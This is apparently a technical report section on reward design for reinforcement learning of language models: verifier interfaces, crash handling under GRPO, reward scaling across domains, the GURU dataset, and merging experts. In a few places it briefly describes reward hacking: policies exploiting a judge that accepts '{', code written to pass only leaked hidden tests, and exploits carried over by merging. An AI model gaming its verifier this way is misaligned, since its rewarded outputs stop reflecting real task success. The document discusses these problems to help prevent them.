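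OpenEnv, which Meta's PyTorch team and Hugging Face launched, standardizes the whole interaction between an agent and its environment. The training program calls `reset()` to start a task and `step()` to carry out an action, and each step returns an observation and a reward. Environments run in isolated containers that the program reaches over the web. OpenEnv lists NVIDIA, Microsoft and Prime Intellect among the members of its technical committee, but still describes the project as experimental.

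The strongest argument for these libraries is reuse. Prime Intellect offers 23 collections through one interface, and a developer can run any collection with a single command. They include about 198,000 software engineering tasks, 137,600 search tasks and 28,600 tasks that use a command line. But the interface standardizes only how a reward reaches the training program. According to NVIDIA's *Task Verification*, each server must define what "good performance" means for its domain.

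### One interface or one verifier

A more radical way to simplify training is to replace the specialized verifiers with one general model. General-Verifier, for example, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that compares a final answer with a reference in any subject. It also gave the best results as the second stage of a hybrid verifier for mathematics.

| | Specialized verifiers, one interface | One general verifier model |
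|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The training code works everywhere, but each new domain needs a verifier | The same model works wherever there is a reference answer |
| Cost | More programming, usually cheap to run | Less programming, but a model call for each answer |
| Coverage | Can crash or give up on unfamiliar formats | Gives some verdict on almost any text |
| Accuracy | High if the rules are complete | Better with ordinary language, but open to tricks |
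| Ease of audit | A failed test case points to a fault in the code | Finding errors takes many labeled answers, and a new version can bring new ones |

High coverage is a limited advantage because verdicts can be wrong. A fault in a Sudoku checker directly affects only the rewards for Sudoku, but if a general model accepted "{" as a correct answer, as one fine-tuned mathematics judge did, a policy could earn rewards that way in every domain. A model that compares answers is also a poor substitute for running a program or checking a proof.

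A preference-based reward model doesn't even need reference answers. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems, once with a rule-based verifier and once with a reward model. They also trained it on 5,000 chat prompts with the reward model. The table shows scores as percentages. The AIME score is an average over three years of the competition, MBPP tests programming, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to a baseline's, adjusted for length.

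| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | MBPP | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, rule-based verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 |

The reward model did nearly as well as the verifier on MATH-500, even when the policy trained only on chat. The verifier did slightly better on the harder AIME problems and on programming. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may itself recognize correct reasoning to some extent.

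These results don't make verifiers unnecessary. Each run had only 60 rounds of training, and exploits often appear later than that. Some Qwen models also improve at mathematics with random rewards, so a random-reward control would help show how much the reward model's judgments contributed. The results are more credible because the gains on MATH-500 came almost entirely from fewer reasoning errors rather than better formatting.

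Larger projects tend to combine the approaches. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), a report on Tencent's Yuanbao search agent, describes a single framework with several verifiers. It uses exact matching for answers with one fixed form and a sandbox for code. For questions whose correct answers can take many forms, separate models for mathematics, logic and science judge whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. Search results have a separate preference model. The framework therefore uses learned models only for tasks where a simple program would often fail.

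### What a zero can mean

The example code in NVIDIA's documentation returns 1.0 if the outcome matches the expected one and 0.0 if it doesn't. The code is only a sketch, but a developer who extends it to return 0 whenever the verifier fails to confirm a match will give the same reward to very different events.

| Event | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | A Sudoku row has two 4s | Give 0 |
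| No decision | VeriEQL cannot tell whether two queries are equivalent | Try another verifier, or leave the rollout out |
| Crash | A mathematical verifier cannot read a set | Leave the rollout out and fix the verifier |
| Timeout | Lean reaches its time limit on a long proof | Retry with more time, unless speed is part of the task |

Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, but the verifier crashes on two of the correct ones. If crashes count as 0, GRPO gives the two accepted rollouts an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so the update makes two correct solutions less likely. If the program leaves out the crashed rollouts, the accepted ones get +1.41, the four wrong ones get −0.71, and the update doesn't penalize the two correct solutions on which the verifier crashed.

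Leaving out rollouts that crash the verifier could slowly shift the policy toward producing more of them. On a problem the policy can't solve, a wrong answer gets a negative advantage but a crash doesn't. A developer should therefore track the crash rate and send the affected outputs to a second verifier when possible.

Some verifiers give different scores to different kinds of failure. In Yin and colleagues' runs, General-Verifier returned 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it found no final answer. With GRPO, if seven rollouts gave wrong answers and the eighth gave none, each wrong answer would get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth rollout would get −2.65. Training would then reinforce the seven wrong answers because they included a final answer. Yin and colleagues used a different algorithm, so their runs did not have this exact problem.

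### A fuller return value

An interface could return a short record instead of a single number. For an answer that crashed a mathematical verifier, it might look like this:

```
verdict:   none
status:    crashed
reward:    none
evidence:  parser could not read "{1, 2}"
verifier:  math-cascade 1.3, time limit 5 s
```

If the status is separate from the verdict, a developer can calculate coverage for each domain, then measure J, the verifier's ability to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones, on the outputs that received a verdict. The training program can also apply a different rule to each status.

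Depending on the domain, the evidence could be the test a program failed, the small database on which two queries disagree, the axioms a proof depends on, or a judge's verdict on each criterion. It lets someone check a suspicious verdict without repeating the whole run. It should go in a log, not in the policy's prompt, because a policy that can read the hidden tests can write code that passes only those tests.

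A verifier's version and settings can change its verdicts. The Verifiers library, for instance, requires Math-Verify 0.8.0 or later but does not fix the exact version. Two developers with the same version of the library could therefore have different versions of Math-Verify and get different rewards for the same answer.

Prime Intellect's library already saves part of this record in a trace of every run, which lists errors separately from rewards and metrics. The training program still needs a rule for handling rollouts that end in an error.

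### When a slight preference counts like a right answer

Rewards from different verifiers may not be comparable, even if every verifier works perfectly. Suppose a training batch contains a math problem with rewards of 0 and 1 and a chat prompt with scores from a reward model, each with four rollouts.

| Task | Rewards | Advantages under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |
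| Chat | 3.0, 3.2, 3.1, 3.3 | −1.34, +0.45, −0.45, +1.34 |

In mathematics, the rewards separate right answers from wrong ones. In chat, the rewards for the best and worst replies differ by 0.3, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that people would prefer the best reply only 57% of the time. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the advantages in mathematics and chat are similar in size, and a slight preference affects the update about as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

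Chat can also gain influence because reward-model scores are almost never equal. In the training log mentioned earlier, 59% of the mathematics groups had identical rewards. At that rate, a batch with equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts has about 41 useful mathematics groups for every 100 useful chat groups, which a developer who looks only at the share of prompts would miss.

GRPO's standardization cancels any rescaling, so dividing all the chat scores by a constant doesn't help. One alternative is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The mathematics advantages in the example then become ±0.5, and the chat advantages range from −0.15 to +0.15. But the original scales now matter, so a reward model whose scores differ by 10 points could far outweigh the verifier.

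Yin and colleagues divided reward-model scores by 20 when they mixed the two kinds of reward. This works because PPO, the older algorithm they used, does not standardize rewards within a group as GRPO does. A chat reply's score then has to rise by 20 points to add as much reward as a correct mathematical answer.

The best divisor for the reward-model scores is hard to know. In one comparison, two models trained on equal parts mathematics and chat. One used the reward model for everything, and the other used a verifier for mathematics and the reduced reward-model scores for chat. The model trained with the verifier scored higher on MATH-500 (81.0% versus 78.6%) but lower on AlpacaEval (46.5% versus 54.0%). Yin and colleagues attribute these differences to the verifier, but that model's chat rewards were also 20 times smaller, which may explain part of its lower AlpacaEval score.

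Training on one domain at a time avoids the problem, since each stage has only one kind of reward. When Yin and colleagues trained with the verifier first and then on chat, the MATH-500 score reached 83.2%, the highest of their 4-billion-parameter runs. But when they reversed the order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%.

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) mixed 0-or-1 mathematics rewards with reward-model scores for chat under GRPO's normalization. Models trained on both domains did worse than models trained on one, and even a mixture with 90% mathematics did worse than mathematics alone. The updates for the two domains often pointed in opposing directions.

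Cai and colleagues remove the part of each update that works against the other. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the mathematics update is (1, 0), and the chat update is (−1, 1). Adding them gives (0, 1), which does nothing for mathematics. The method changes the mathematics update to (0.5, 0.5) and the chat update to (0, 1), for a total of (0.5, 1.5), which helps both. It is applied separately to each part of the network. Compared with ordinary mixing, it raised the average score by 4.3 points for a Llama model and 4.5 for a Qwen model. The method deals with the direction of the updates, so a developer would still have to decide how much a slight preference should count.

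### GURU: six domains with rewards of 0 and 1

Cheng and colleagues avoid most of the scale problem by using only rewards of 0 and 1. Their dataset, GURU, covers six domains with three types of verifier.

| Domain | Typical task | Verifier | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Competition problems | Answer matching | 54,400 |
| Code | Programming problems | Test suites | 18,100 |
| Science | Questions collected from the web | General-Verifier | 3,600 |
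| Logic | ARC grids and puzzles with written clues | Answer matching | 6,300 |
| Simulation | Predicting a program's output or input without running it | Answer matching | 3,700 |
| Tabular | Questions about tables | Answer matching | 6,100 |

These come from about 685,000 original examples. Cheng and colleagues removed duplicates and faulty items, and limited the size of some collections. They then had a weak model and a strong model attempt each remaining example 16 times, and discarded it if any of these conditions held:

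- The weak model succeeded at least 15 times, so the example was too easy.
- The strong model never succeeded, so the example was probably faulty or unsuitable.
- The weak model succeeded more often than the strong one, which often meant that the reference was wrong.

For science, where the data and the verifier were less reliable, they also required a gap of at least 50 percentage points between the two models. This filtering removed 89% of the science examples left after the earlier steps.

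Filtering by pass rate can catch some verifier errors as well as bad references. If a verifier rejects every form of a correct answer, the strong model never succeeds and the filter removes the example. But the pass rate alone doesn't show whether the question, the reference or the verifier caused the failure, so the error may go unfixed. The third condition also discards some good examples by chance. If both models have a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and each makes 16 attempts, the weak one will have more successes about 43% of the time.

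To see how well skills transfer, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time. Math, code and science improved even when the training examples came from another domain. Logic, simulation and tabular tasks improved substantially only with training in the same domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data already included a lot of math, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out those skills.

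Transfer was clear on easier mathematics and programming tests but much weaker on two harder ones, the 2024 AIME (mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming). In a separate experiment, training on only the harder mathematics problems instead of the unfiltered set raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, which tests short programs, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

A model trained on all six domains together did about as well in each as a model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. The mixed model had more training, with 18,000 examples, 3,000 from each domain, while each single-domain model saw only the 3,000 from its own. The experiment shows little interference between the domains, but not that mixing is more efficient.

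After training on all of GURU, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3% on 17 benchmarks, 7.9 points more than the best comparable open model. The 32-billion-parameter model led by 6.7 points. About 2.3 points of the smaller model's lead come from one benchmark of logic puzzles, where it scored 39.4% and the runner-up scored 1.0%. The comparison models had trained mainly on mathematics and science, and two of them did better on MATH-500. GURU's advantage was therefore in breadth, as expected from a dataset with more domains.

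### Mixing domains or merging experts

A developer can also train a separate expert for each domain and combine the experts afterward. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, compare three ways to get one model that handles mathematics, science, code, instruction following and agent tasks:

- **Mixing** trains one model on examples from all five domains.
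- **Merging** adds up the changes that training made to each expert's parameters, multiplies the sum by 0.6, and adds the result to the original model.
- **Distillation** has a new model write its own answers while the expert for that domain supplies target probabilities for every token.

The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks for two Qwen3 models, together with two individual results. IFBench tests instruction following. The row for separate experts uses the right expert for each benchmark, so it describes five models. The last column includes training the experts where the method needs them.

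| Method | 4B average | 8B average | 4B, IFBench | 8B, AIME 2026 | GPU-hours, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.0 | 42.0 | 30.3 | 14.6 | |
| Separate experts | 63.9 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 5,220 |
| Mixing | 62.3 | 54.6 | 39.8 | 47.2 | 3,042 |
| Merging | 63.7 | 53.7 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 5,220 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 53.2 | 47.3 | 41.0 | 5,960 |

The averages are close, but the methods have different strengths. Mixing did best on AIME with the larger model because science and code training also help with mathematics. It did worst on instruction following, which gets no such help and made up only 19% of the mixed data. Merging also lost much of the instruction-following gain. Distillation stayed close to the experts in every domain but did not beat them on average, since it only teaches the new model to copy them.

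Wu and colleagues recommend merging when the experts already exist, because it then takes only minutes. Mixing takes the least compute when starting from nothing, but the developer has to choose the proportions carefully. Distillation makes sense when keeping each domain's gains matters more than saving compute. With 32 attempts per problem, the 4-billion-parameter model solved no more AIME problems after any of these methods than the original did, so the methods mainly improved its chance of getting the right answer on the first attempt.

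Merging also avoids the reward-scale problem, because each domain has its own training run and each expert can use whatever scale suits its verifier. But if an expert has learned to exploit its verifier, merging will carry that behavior into the merged model, and distillation will train the new model to imitate it. Neither method checks the final model's outputs with a verifier while combining the experts.

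*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reaches similar conclusions about computing time. Mixing took 58.3% of the computing time needed to train five experts and distill them into one model. Averaged over nine benchmarks, mixing scored 61.2, distillation scored 61.6, and the best method of merging parameters scored 61.0. With similar amounts of training, mixing scored about 4 points higher than merging.

In this study, mixing did not hurt instruction following. The mixed model scored 61.2 on IFBench, compared with 59.5 for the instruction-following expert, even though the proportions of the five domains were nearly the same as in Wu and colleagues' experiment. But the starting models differed. Wu and colleagues began with models that the Qwen team had already fully trained, while *To Mix or To Merge* began with a base model and first trained it to imitate 14 million example answers. The loss from mixing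 therefore seems to depend on more than the choice of domains.

Results from other studies are also mixed. Cai and colleagues found clear interference between mathematics and chat, which may have come from differences in rewards as well as tasks. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, report trade-offs even among mathematics, code, science, tool use and safety. They found that the domains both helped and harmed each other considerably, but that these effects nearly canceled out. Their method therefore compares short segments of reasoning, strengthening those that help another domain and contrasting them with those that interfere. On average, it scored 1.05 points above training on single domains.

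Tencent's search agent combines reinforcement learning with distillation. Training a smaller version only on search tasks improved its searching but lowered most of its scores in mathematics, science and logic. The developers therefore added a second stage, in which a verifier still rewards search tasks while expert models in mathematics, coding, logic and science supervise the other tasks. This restored the general abilities, but it raises the question of scale again, because the same update combines search advantages, which are normalized rewards, with a signal for the other tasks that is a difference between two models' log-probabilities.
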